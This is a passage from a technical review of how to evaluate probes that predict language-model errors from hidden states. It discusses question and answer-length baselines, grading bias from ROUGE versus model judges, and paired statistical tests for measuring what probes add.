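Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that hidden states contain a transferable signal of the model's own competence which the question's meaning doesn't provide. The transfer results count against the idea that the probe merely recognises TriviaQA topics. However, the comparison changed both the input and the classifier. The probe used the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, while the text embeddings went into a logistic regression. The regression can fit the training questions more closely, which could explain why it did better than the probe on TriviaQA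 and worse elsewhere. Fitting both kinds of classifier to both kinds of input would show whether the choice of classifier explains these results.

The study also can't show that the signal concerns the model's *own* competence, because it includes no probe on a different language model's hidden states. Almost any large language model has been trained on more text about London than about Hungerford, a small English town. A different model's hidden states might reflect that difference better than a sentence embedding does, and so predict the studied model's errors.

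### Subtracting the question's share

Seo and colleagues tried to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the question. They describe three shortcuts that let a probe do well without information about the model's knowledge.

- **Broken questions** have several right answers, but the dataset accepts only one. Daniel Bernoulli worked in physics, mathematics and medicine, for example, and the ParaRel dataset accepts only "physics". A probe can learn to predict "wrong" whenever a question asks for someone's field of work.
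- **Domain** is the history-and-chemistry effect described earlier.
- **Question type** covers differences such as the one between yes/no and open questions.

They assume that a probe's score A is roughly the sum of a part from the question and a part from the model:

A(question and model) ≈ A(question) + A(model)

To estimate the question part, they embed each question with Sentence-BERT and train a classifier to predict whether the language model will answer correctly. They call this classifier's score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They reason that Sentence-BERT can represent simple properties such as domain but is too small to contain much factual knowledge. Subtracting the AQE from the probe's score gives the model part.

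The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3 8B, using small neural networks as probes. "New domains" means the test questions come from subjects absent from training. The researchers built the *Explain* dataset, which consists of requests to describe a person, place or work.

| Dataset | Question only (AQE) | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.8261 | 0.8876 | 0.0615 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.5755 | 0.7034 | 0.1279 |
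| Mintaka | 0.6667 | 0.7709 | 0.1042 |
| Mintaka, no yes/no or number questions | 0.6406 | 0.7570 | 0.1164 |
| The same, new domains | 0.6162 | 0.7279 | 0.1117 |
| Explain | 0.6940 | 0.8468 | 0.1528 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.6189 | 0.6855 | 0.0666 |

The paper reports the first Mintaka difference as 0.0854, but the difference between its scores is 0.1042. It also lists two different AQE scores for HotpotQA, so the table omits that dataset.

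On ParaRel, a classifier given only the question scored 0.83, so a probe score of 0.89 on that dataset is little evidence of self-knowledge. An output baseline also outscored the probe on new domains, with 0.7312 on ParaRel and 0.7551 on Mintaka. For this baseline, Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its top candidates for the first token.

### Do the two parts add up?

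Seo and colleagues state the assumption that scores add up but do not test it. It can't be literally true for AUROC, because two useless predictors score 0.5 each, and adding those scores would give their combination a perfect 1. Counting only the part of each score above 0.5 avoids that problem, but the same information still adds less to a high score than to a low one, which is a more serious problem.

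To see how much less, suppose the question signal and the model signal are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) equals the AUROC, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The best combination of the two signals then satisfies

z²(both) = z²(question) + z²(model)

Suppose the model signal alone has an AUROC of 0.75, so its z is 0.674. If the question signal is useless, its AUROC is 0.5 and the combination's is 0.75, a difference of 0.25. If the question signal alone has an AUROC of 0.83, its z is 0.954, and the combination has a z of √(0.954² + 0.674²) = 1.168, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88. The difference is then only 0.05, even though the model signal is equally informative in both cases.

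In most of the datasets in the table, the difference grew after the researchers removed shortcuts, and they concluded that probes make more use of model-side information when question-side effects are weaker. On ParaRel, the difference rose from 0.06 to 0.13. Under the formula above, however, the model signal needed to produce these scores would have fallen from an AUROC of 0.78 on the original questions to 0.69 on the new domains. Real scores won't follow this formula exactly, but it shows that the apparent increase in the use of model-side information could be an artefact of subtraction.

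The two signals also overlap. Models tend to answer questions about famous people more accurately, so a famous name in the question and a hidden state that reflects successful recall both predict a correct answer. Subtraction attributes all of this overlap to the question, which understates what the hidden state contains. But Sentence-BERT will miss some properties of the question, such as how obscure a name is, and subtraction wrongly attributes their effect to the model. Because these errors work in opposite directions, the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on self-knowledge.

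Seo and colleagues describe their measure as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides a joint result among the factors behind it. A full Shapley value would average what the model signal adds to the question signal with what it adds on its own. In the example with scores of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.88, that is the average of 0.05 and 0.25, or 0.15. Nobody can compute this for a real probe, because every hidden state mixes the two signals and the model's part cannot be measured alone. The AQE is best used as an ordinary question baseline, reported next to the probe's score.

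### A model's own hidden states against another's

A better test of self-knowledge uses the hidden states of a second language model instead of the sentence embedding, since the second model can represent the question's topic, its difficulty and the fame of its subject as well as the first model can.

On full test sets, Ashuach and colleagues mostly found that a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. They point out that this result, from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, is ambiguous because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A probe on the second model could therefore predict the first model's correctness by detecting whether the second model would answer correctly. Both models might have private information about their own correctness that this comparison misses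 because it usually supports the same prediction.

To separate these possibilities, they trained the probes on all the training questions but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain on those questions because the two models' labels are opposites there, so a probe could learn to reverse the second model's signal. On factual questions, probes on the model's own hidden states did better than probes on other models' hidden states. At the best layer, the lead over the strongest other model was 0.03 to 0.08 on TriviaQA. The lead was close to zero in the early layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15 onward, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. On mathematics there was no consistent lead at any depth.

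The result on factual questions is real but small. The paper's percentages imply that the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on the TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions where the models disagreed. The test also puts the second model's probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma's hidden state shows that Gemma knows an answer, the probe will normally predict that Llama knows it too, which is always wrong on these questions. The lead of the models' own probes is therefore evidence that hidden states contain some model-specific information, but part of that lead comes from the second model's probe being misled.

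In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole models instead of training probes. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer questions in the exam benchmark MMLU correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

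Those two accuracies only weakly support that conclusion. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. If neither predictor beats the majority class, a tie between them doesn't show that they have the same information.

Their generalised correctness model is more useful as a baseline. They trained Qwen3 8B on past answers from eight models, each labelled right or wrong. It predicted the correctness of Llama 3.1 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama's answers and 0.807 for Llama's own P(True). For Gemma 3 27B the three scores were 0.865, 0.811 and 0.707. The generalised model reads the answer as well as the question, so its score can also reflect Qwen3 8B's own ability to answer the question. It is a strong baseline for the detector claim, but it can't show how predictable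 errors are from the question alone.

Two other studies also found no clear advantage for a model's own information. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), probes used hidden states from before the model had solved any question to predict its accuracy under different image conditions. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the partial correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.44 when the probe used the model's own hidden states, and 0.35 and 0.33 when it used those of two other models. The difference of 0.09 between the model's own states and the better of the other two had an interval from −0.11 to +0.28, which doesn't rule out a useful advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's. After training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its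 own.

Together, these studies suggest that most of the information a probe detects before the model answers is also available to any similar model that reads the question. The best evidence that probes also detect information specific to the model comes from factual recall, where models plausibly differ because each has learned different obscure facts.

### Does the probe or the model track difficulty?

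A baseline that uses only the question may match a probe for two different reasons. The probe may be picking up features such as topic, which predict errors but which the model doesn't use to judge how hard a question is. Or the model may represent difficulty, and the baseline may have learned to estimate it from the text. A match therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of difficulty.

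Neither explanation supports the self-knowledge claim as defined earlier, which requires something beyond general difficulty. The probe should transfer to new subjects if it detects a representation of difficulty, but not if it has learned a list of hard topics. The transfer from trivia to cities and birth years fits the first explanation, though the failure on GSM8K shows that any such representation is limited to certain kinds of question. Ashuach and colleagues also found that much of the predictive performance on factual questions remained when they cut each question down to its names and nouns, so familiarity with the things a question mentions may be a large part of what these probes detect.

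Some models reason longer on questions they can't answer. Aijaz and colleagues found that Gemma 4 12B wrote an average of 1,062 tokens of reasoning on Arabic facts unknown to it and 561 on known ones. The largest model they tested, gpt-oss-120B, also wrote about twice as much on unknown facts, while Qwen3.6 35B showed no difference. Something related to difficulty must affect how long Gemma and gpt-oss reason, though it may only be that they keep failing to settle on an answer.

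Changing the hidden state directly is a stronger test of whether the model uses what the probe detects. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) trained a probe for difficulty and then pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction. The probe's output changed as intended, but the length of the model's reasoning did not. This is evidence against the model using that direction to control how long it reasons, but it is not conclusive, because the experiment tested one strength of push and the paper also found that information about difficulty was spread over many directions.

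## Baselines from the answer's length and wording

A probe that uses a hidden state taken during or after the model's answer needs an answer baseline as well as a question baseline, because that state can also reflect the answer's length and wording. If an answer baseline that uses only those features scores as well as the probe, the probe may have learned only that wrong answers tend to be longer or more hesitant.

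### Building an answer baseline

The simplest length baseline is a logistic classifier fitted to the number of tokens in the answer. The training labels determine whether long answers get high or low scores, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that longer is worse. But a single coefficient can only represent a steady rise or fall in the score as length increases. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's solutions to competition mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, got 93.3% right in the third and fourth groups but only 44.4% in the group with the longest solutions. The decline was much smaller for QwQ-32B. A separate coefficient for each length group, fitted to each model, can capture such patterns. If the researcher has several sampled answers to each question, the average and standard deviation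 of their lengths are useful extra inputs to the classifier.

The TF-IDF classifier described earlier can also be applied to the wording of answers. It may learn that "unfortunately" predicts a wrong answer, or that certain answers are usually wrong, as in the identifier task of Li and colleagues. A sentence embedding of the answer is a stronger baseline, though a large embedding model may represent whether a claim is true.

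A hedging measure counts expressions of doubt. *Know When to Stop* (2026) counts phrases such as "wait, no" per 100 tokens, because a raw count would mostly measure length. It also found that incorrect reasoning recomputes numbers and contradicts itself more often than correct reasoning of similar length. A baseline should therefore include wording as well as length.

### How length enters twice

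Length can affect both the score that predicts correctness and the rule that marks answers right or wrong. The probability of a whole answer, for example, is a product of numbers below 1, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. (Normalising by length, described earlier, reduces this effect.) Many marking rules also penalise long answers. A common one is ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the answer has n words, the reference has m, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has L words, then

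ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (n + m)

Researchers often mark an answer right if its word-overlap score against the reference is at least 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference was "1813". The score is 2 × 1 / (12 + 1), or 0.15, so the rule marks a correct answer wrong. With a one-word reference, the rule marks every answer of six or more words wrong. In another example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so the rule marks a wrong answer right.

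Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what marking errors do to AUROC. Let r be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and w the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to the predictor's score, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (r + w − 1)

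If r and w are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.8 becomes 0.74. All AUROCs move towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the predictors' ranking stays the same.

Grading errors that depend on answer length can change how predictors rank. Suppose a model gives 50 short right answers, 50 long right ones, 50 short wrong ones and 50 long wrong ones. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. Suppose the grading rule then marks all the long right answers wrong. The 50 answers it marks right are all short, while the 150 it marks wrong include 100 long ones. A predictor that favours short answers ranks 50 × 100 = 5,000 of the 7,500 pairs correctly and ties on the other 2,500. Ties count as half, so its measured AUROC is (5,000 + 1,250) / 7,500, or 0.83.

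Probes are especially vulnerable to errors in the labels because they learn from them. A probe trained on ROUGE labels can improve its score by learning which correct answers ROUGE labels as incorrect.

### What changed under a better judge

Janiak and colleagues tested detectors of false answers on three question-answering datasets, labeling the answers first with ROUGE-L and then with GPT-4o mini, which judged each answer against the reference. Eigenscore and effective rank measure how spread out the model's hidden states are, and neither requires training on labels. These are the AUROCs for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches.

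| Score | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Answer length beat every detector under ROUGE labels. Semantic entropy ranked last under those labels but first under the judge's. The paper's headline drop of "up to 45.9%" is for perplexity, whose score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage was calculated by dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to 0.852, the drop is 31%.

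The labels differed so much because Mistral often answered in full sentences. Janiak and colleagues report that it got 7.8% of these questions right when scored by ROUGE and 39.0% when scored by the judge. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the figures were 20.9% and 35.8%.

To check the judge, the researchers had three people mark 200 of Mistral's answers. Agreement with their marks, corrected for chance, was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. People agreed with 74% of the judge's "false" marks but only 40% of ROUGE's. These figures probably make ROUGE look worse than it usually is, because the researchers chose answers on which it disagreed with the judge. The sample must also have included many answers on which the two agreed, since each marked 95.7% of the false answers as false, although an appendix implies that they disagreed on every answer. The paper does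 not give the proportions.

Length remained useful even with the judge's labels. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, with examples in the prompt.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Answer length | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
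| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The best length feature comes within 0.04 of the best detector on both models, so the claim that length rivals complex detectors is fair in this setting. But the best length feature differs between the models, and someone without labels would not know which to use. Without examples in the prompt, the best length feature trails semantic entropy by 0.08 on Llama and 0.07 on Mistral.

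Refusals may partly explain why answer length predicts correctness. Janiak and colleagues count them as false answers, and Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when given examples. These refusals made up about 27% of its answers counted as false. "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a typical correct answer such as "Paris", and a wording baseline would easily detect it. Researchers should therefore analyse refusals separately.

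None of these detectors is a probe trained on correctness labels, so the study doesn't compare such a probe with length. Santilli and colleagues did include probes among the eight predictors they compared on four models and four datasets. How the probes, perplexity and answer probability ranked against each other depended heavily on the rule used to mark answers. Length baselines were competitive under rules based on word overlap or text embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The prompt asked for a single complete sentence, which probably made answer lengths more uniform and therefore less predictive of correctness.

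### The length of reasoning

Output length is often a strong predictor of correctness for models that reason before answering, and biased marking is not the main explanation for these models. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared only the final number or option letter with the reference, so extra words could not cause a right answer to be marked wrong. Output length still reached an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark, well above the earlier values of 0.62 to 0.79 that Althoubi cites for reasoning models.

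Longer reasoning could go with more errors because hard questions lead to both. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) controlled for this by comparing several attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were still less likely to be right across the ten models it studied. Length therefore contains some information about correctness that a baseline using only the question cannot have. The share of steps spent on abandoned approaches predicted correctness better than length did.

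A probe on a reasoning trace could use length in the same way. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) warns that probes on a full trace may overfit to superficial patterns in it. Including the reasoning sometimes made hallucination detection worse for Qwen3-8B.

*U-Space* (2026) found that wrong answers came after longer reasoning on all four of its benchmarks, with median lengths 1.33 to 4.79 times those for right answers. To separate length from uncertainty, it had a model answer without any reasoning, then inserted longer and longer counting sequences before the same answer, checked that the model would still give that answer, and measured how the uncertainty scores changed. Running a probe on these texts would show whether its score changes with length alone. A change would be a warning sign, but not proof, that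 the probe relies on length, because long counting sequences are unlike anything in its training data.

### When different authors write the right and wrong answers

Some benchmarks supply ready-made answers for the model to read. If the right and wrong answers came from different processes, wording alone may be enough to tell them apart. In HaluEval, for example, ChatGPT was asked to write the false answers. Janiak and colleagues found that these also tend to be longer, and took this as evidence of a fundamental link between length and falsehood. The difference in length could just as easily reflect how ChatGPT writes when asked for a false answer.

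Hussain and Kantarcioglu argue that flaws of this kind explain much of the reported progress in detecting false answers. Their text-similarity control, which uses no hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their probe, DRIFT, is a linear classifier trained on the differences between hidden states at four of the model's upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers and 0.62 when the model generated new ones.

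The drop of 0.34 is strong evidence that the original score would mislead anyone who wanted to use the probe on a model's own answers. It is weaker evidence that the probe relied on the wording of the supplied answers. The second task may be harder, since a model's own mistakes are probably subtler than false answers written deliberately. The same paper's version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe also scored only 0.54 on the supplied answers, which is surprising if the labels are so easy to predict from the wording.

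The text-similarity control is also hard to interpret. The paper defines it as

score = cos(TF-IDF of the false answer, TF-IDF of the reference answer)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts with the same mix of words and 0 for texts with no words in common. This formula gives one score to a *pair* of texts. If each pair supplies one right and one wrong answer, both get the same score and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The 0.98 must therefore come from some other calculation. If the control compared each answer with the reference, it was using the answer key, which a fair baseline cannot do. A TF-IDF classifier trained on single answers and tested on new questions would show much more clearly how far wording gives away the label.

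Several numbers in the paper also conflict.

- **HaluBench:** a figure puts the control at about 0.50, while the main table gives 0.77. DRIFT scored 0.91 there, so its lead is either 0.41 or 0.14.
- **RAGTruth:** the summary says that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but the table includes a 0.78 and a 0.39.
- **MedHallu:** DRIFT's score is 0.55 in the main table and 0.89 in a later one.

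The general warning about supplied answers is sound, but these conflicts make the paper an unreliable source for the size of the effect.

### Testing what detectors use in a reasoning trace

In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) asked whether detectors that examine reasoning depend on it or mainly use the final answer. They edited each reasoning trace in two ways. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one, and REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the final answer. Both edits leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and every answer keeps its original label.

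They also built TRACT, a detector that uses only surface features of the text. It draws ten reasoning traces for each question, splits them into steps, drops the steps that state the answer, and computes 11 features. These are five of them.

| Feature | How to compute it | Higher values suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Question rate | question marks per step | wrong |
| Words per step | total words / number of steps | wrong |
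| Hedge slope | slope of a line fitted to the hedge words in step i against i/T, where T is the number of steps | wrong |
| Longest trace | the largest T among the ten traces | wrong |
| Final-step divergence | 1 − (shared words / all distinct words) for the last steps of two traces, averaged over all pairs | wrong |

The list of hedge words includes "maybe", "might" and "however". If a trace has four steps with 0, 0, 1 and 2 hedge words, the positions i/T are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the fitted slope is 2.8. TRACT averages the slope over the ten traces, as it does with the first two features. It then rescales all 11 features and adds them with fixed weights, without training on correctness labels. Six of the features count for less when steps average close to 28 words, because the researchers found them less reliable in long prose.

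Across five models and four benchmarks, TRACT's AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.84 after either edit. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it outperformed the seven other detectors for every model. Surface features can therefore predict correctness fairly well in some settings, even without the final answer. RACE, a detector that combines several measures of consistency in the reasoning and the answer, was much less stable. With Gemma 3 27B on GPQA Diamond, its AUROC was 0.24 under FORCE and 0.59 under REMOVE.

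However, the comparison favours TRACT, which drops the announced answer before computing anything, so its scores after the two edits were bound to be similar. Detectors that measure agreement among final answers were bound to score 0.5 under FORCE, because the edit makes those answers identical. FORCE also makes every answer correct while some labels still mark it wrong, so a detector that scores the new answer correctly appears to fail. The tests show which part of the text a detector depends on, but depending on the answer is a fault only if someone claims that the detector measures the quality of the reasoning.

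The final answers also contain useful information that TRACT does not use. On competition mathematics with Amazon's Nova Pro, combining TRACT with exact agreement among the answers raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.93.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested only detectors that use text, so their results don't directly apply to probes on hidden states. But TRACT's features would make a good baseline for a probe that scores reasoning, preferably with weights fitted to the same labels as the probe. The comparison would have to be by question, because TRACT gives all ten traces for a question a single score, which can't separate correct attempts from incorrect ones.

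### Remedies and their costs

If the model writes all the answers, the right and wrong ones have the same author. However, someone has to grade every new answer, and a strong model may make too few mistakes to train a probe on. Its right and wrong answers can still differ in length and style, so answer baselines are still necessary.

Marking can be exact when answers are numbers or option letters. For free text, a language model is usually the best practical judge, but Santilli and colleagues recommend checking it against people on each new task. They had four people mark each of 450 answers. The judge should also be a different model from any used in the detector, since shared errors may inflate the detector's score. If a judge would take too much compute, ROUGE-L recall (L / m in the notation above) is an alternative. It doesn't mark long answers down, but it gives higher scores to answers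 that list several guesses. It helps to report the length baseline next to the probe under any marking rule. If length does far better under one rule than under another, as it did for Mistral, the first rule is probably biased.

Length matching tests how well a probe works when length can't help. One version computes AUROC only over pairs of right and wrong answers whose lengths differ by less than, for example, 10%, so length alone should score about 0.5. The estimate is noisier because fewer pairs remain. Matching can also be too strict, because a model may write more precisely when it is unsure, and matching removes that real signal along with any marking bias. It therefore suits the added-information claim better than the detector claim, since someone who only wants to catch errors can use length freely. Another option is to fit a linear function of length to the scores and subtract its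 prediction from each one. Althoubi notes that the developers of this correction doubted that a linear fit would suffice for multi-step reasoning, and the rise and fall of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with length supports that doubt.

Asking for answers of a fixed length also changes their content. When Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, wrong ones were on average more than twice as long as right ones. When they asked for long answers, the averages were almost equal (197.1 and 196.9), but accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.4%. They conclude that length contributes to errors. That may be true, but longer answers also give the judge more claims to mark wrong. In either case, a probe evaluated on the long answers is tested on a different set of mistakes.

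A researcher can easily exclude the final answer from a probe's input by taking the hidden state from just before the model states it, without running the model again. The probe then loses any information in the answer itself, which is a drawback if the aim is to catch errors. Excluding the final answer may also fail to hide it, because the earlier reasoning often already states the conclusion, as Kirin found.

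## Measuring what the probe adds to its baselines

To measure what a probe adds to a baseline, researchers can fit one predictor to the baseline's features and another to those features plus the hidden states, then see how much the score rises. This is better than comparing the probe's and baseline's separate scores, which can't show whether the two use the same information. A probe can match the baseline by using different information, or beat it and still depend on the same cue.

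### Similar scores, different information

If a baseline and a probe each have an AUROC of 0.75 and detect the same thing, a predictor that uses both will also score 0.75. If their signals are independent instead, the earlier formula for combining two signals gives a joint score of 0.83. On Li and colleagues' multiple-choice task, the baseline for Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.820, hidden states scored 0.829, and the two together scored 0.849. Adding hidden states to the baseline therefore raised the score by 0.029, although hidden states alone scored only 0.009 higher than the baseline.

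Subtracting separate scores can even give the wrong sign. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a hidden state that contains a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it open. Few words are that ambiguous, so a probe on this hidden state would score below a baseline that knows only the word, yet the two together would beat either alone. They propose the measure

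gain over baseline = score(baseline and hidden states) − score(baseline)

One test used ELMo, with each word's initial vector as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits of information about part of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The joint measure gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent difference between the layers therefore came from information that the word's initial vector already supplied.

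A probe that beats a baseline may still get most of its score from the same cue as the baseline. Subtracting the score of the hidden states alone from the joint score measures what the probe missed in the baseline. For Qwen, this difference was 0.020 on multiple choice and 0.047 in the identifier task, where the probe missed much of the useful information in the identifiers. A difference near zero suggests that the probe already captures whatever is useful in the baseline, as Wang and colleagues found for log-probability and grammar.

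### The comparison step by step

1. Assign whole questions to the training or test data, together with all their sampled answers and rewordings.
2. Using only the training data, choose the baseline's features and settings with as much searching as the probe gets.
3. Fit three predictors to the same labels: one on the baseline features, one on the hidden states and one on both.
4. Score all three on the same test questions, and subtract the baseline's score from the joint score.
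5. Resample the test questions to get an interval for this gain.

The joint predictor is the hardest to build well. If a classifier receives 3,584 hidden-state numbers and nine baseline features as one list, the nine can easily have little effect on its predictions, especially if the researcher compresses the list first. Li and colleagues avoid this by *stacking*. They fit a logistic classifier to each group of features, then combine the resulting scores with another logistic classifier. Their baseline uses five groups: the chosen answer, its surface form, its text, the output probabilities and samples, and the prompt. The joint predictor adds a sixth score from the hidden states.

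The second classifier has to train on the first classifiers' scores for cases outside their training data, because their scores on training cases would look far more reliable than they are.

Li and colleagues also check that the combined baseline scores no more than 0.02 below any of its five parts. Without this check, hidden states could appear to help only because the baseline combined its features badly.

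The gain depends heavily on what the baseline contains. Llama 3.1 8B often explained its multiple-choice answers. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, its AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.769 and the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. In one of Kirin's experiments, adding question features to a baseline of log-probabilities cut the gain from 0.153 to 0.053. Researchers should therefore report all three scores next to the gain.

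### The paired bootstrap

Two predictors tested on the same questions tend to do well or badly together, because an unusually easy test set raises both scores. The paired bootstrap accounts for this by computing both AUROCs on the same random sample of questions, drawn with replacement from the test set and equal to it in size. The researcher records the difference between the two AUROCs and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval for the difference.

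*pROC*, an R package, uses 2,000 bootstrap resamples by default and samples positive and negative cases separately. If questions have several answers each, the researcher should resample whole questions with all their answers, because answers to the same question are not independent.

Separate intervals for the two scores can hide a real difference. The standard error of a difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

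where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. As *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* explains, the correlation arises because the same cases contribute to both AUROCs. Suppose a probe scores 0.72 and a baseline 0.68, each with a standard error of 0.035. Their separate 95% intervals run from 0.65 to 0.79 and from 0.61 to 0.75, so they overlap heavily. If ρ is 0.9, however, the standard error of the difference is only 0.016, and the interval for the lead of 0.04 runs from 0.01 to 0.07.

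DeLong's test estimates the same correlation with a formula instead of resampling, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes. Its standard form treats all cases as independent, so the bootstrap is the safer choice when questions have several answers. Neither method accounts for variation from training. To measure that variation, the researcher has to repeat the splits and refit the predictors.

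### How many errors a test needs

Small test sets can't resolve small gains, and the number that usually matters is the number of errors. A common approximation by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error of an AUROC of A from n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Suppose 60 of 700 answers are wrong and a probe has an AUROC of 0.68. Then Q₁ is 0.515 and Q₂ is 0.550. The approximation is not symmetric between the classes, so the standard error is 0.039 if wrong answers are the positive class and 0.032 if right answers are. The 95% interval is about 0.61 to 0.75.

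Ten times as many right answers would reduce the standard error only slightly, to between 0.030 and 0.038, while four times as many wrong answers would reduce it to about 0.02.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive, but often not enough to detect a small gain. If each score has a standard error of 0.035, a gain of 0.02 is distinguishable from zero only if the two scores have a correlation above about 0.96. Li and colleagues could detect a gain of 0.0016, with an interval from 0.0006 to 0.0028, because they had 8,664 responses and adding the hidden states hardly changed the baseline's ranking.

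### A physics test with eight baselines

*Confidence Without Cause* compares a probe with an unusually wide range of baselines. The probe predicts whether a model's confidence depends on irrelevant details, rather than whether its answer is correct. The study's dataset, DECOY, has 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in one such detail. Algebra software confirmed for every family that the detail cannot change the answer. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the laboratory's floor area, which ranges from 10 to 80 m² across versions. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered 36 J every time, but the probability it gave that answer was almost two-thirds lower in the last version than in the first.

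The researchers called a family sensitive if the log-probability of the right answer fell by at least 0.5 nats from the first version to any other, a drop of at least 39% in probability. They fixed this threshold before training any probes. A family can be sensitive even if the model never answers correctly. For example, Qwen got all four versions of one problem wrong, but its log-probability for the right answer, a torque of 6.928 N·m, fell by 10 nats when the text included an unrelated torque of 6.9 N·m.

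The main test used 135 families, of which 70 were sensitive. The probe was a logistic classifier on the last prompt token's hidden state, averaged over the four versions. The researchers trained it on 134 families, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every family. The table compares it with the eight predictors that use no hidden states.

| Predictor | Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
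| Probe at layer 18 | hidden states | 0.760 |
| Fitted entropy | next-token probabilities | 0.727 |
| Combined baseline | nine features, including entropy and prompt length | 0.705 |
| Two-version check | the model's outputs on two versions | 0.668 |
| Prompt wording | TF-IDF on the prompt | 0.651 |
| Answer wording | TF-IDF on the answer and its rationale | 0.646 |
| Reasoning wording | the model's chain of thought | 0.599 |
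| Agreement among samples | repeated answers | 0.537 |
| Language model as judge | a judgement without examples | 0.480 |

The probe's lead over fitted entropy is 0.033, with a paired 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. The researchers would need roughly ten times as many families to distinguish a lead of this size from zero. The probe's score may also be too high, because it is the best score from 28 layers and because 71% of the held-out families shared a cluster of similar templates with training families. A probe trained to predict correctness scored 0.766 on the same sensitivity labels, so the sensitivity probe may partly detect how hard a problem is. The sensitivity probe's AUROC was still 0.738 after the researchers removed the part of its score that the correctness probe could explain.

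Adding hidden states to the combined baseline raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. This joint predictor led entropy alone by only 0.045, because the combined baseline scored 0.022 below entropy alone despite including it. On these point estimates, the combined baseline would fail the check that Li and colleagues use. Nine features may have been too many for so few families. The joint predictor's probabilities were also less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.224, against 0.214 for entropy and 0.204 for the probe alone.

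The researchers later tested a probe with fixed weights on 15 new families, where it scored 0.820. Ten families restated a quantity in different units, and eight of them were sensitive. The other five added a distracting number, and two of them were sensitive. A predictor that used only the type of family would score 0.70 on this set. Within the two types, the probe scored 0.69 and 0.67, so its 0.820 comes partly from telling the types apart.

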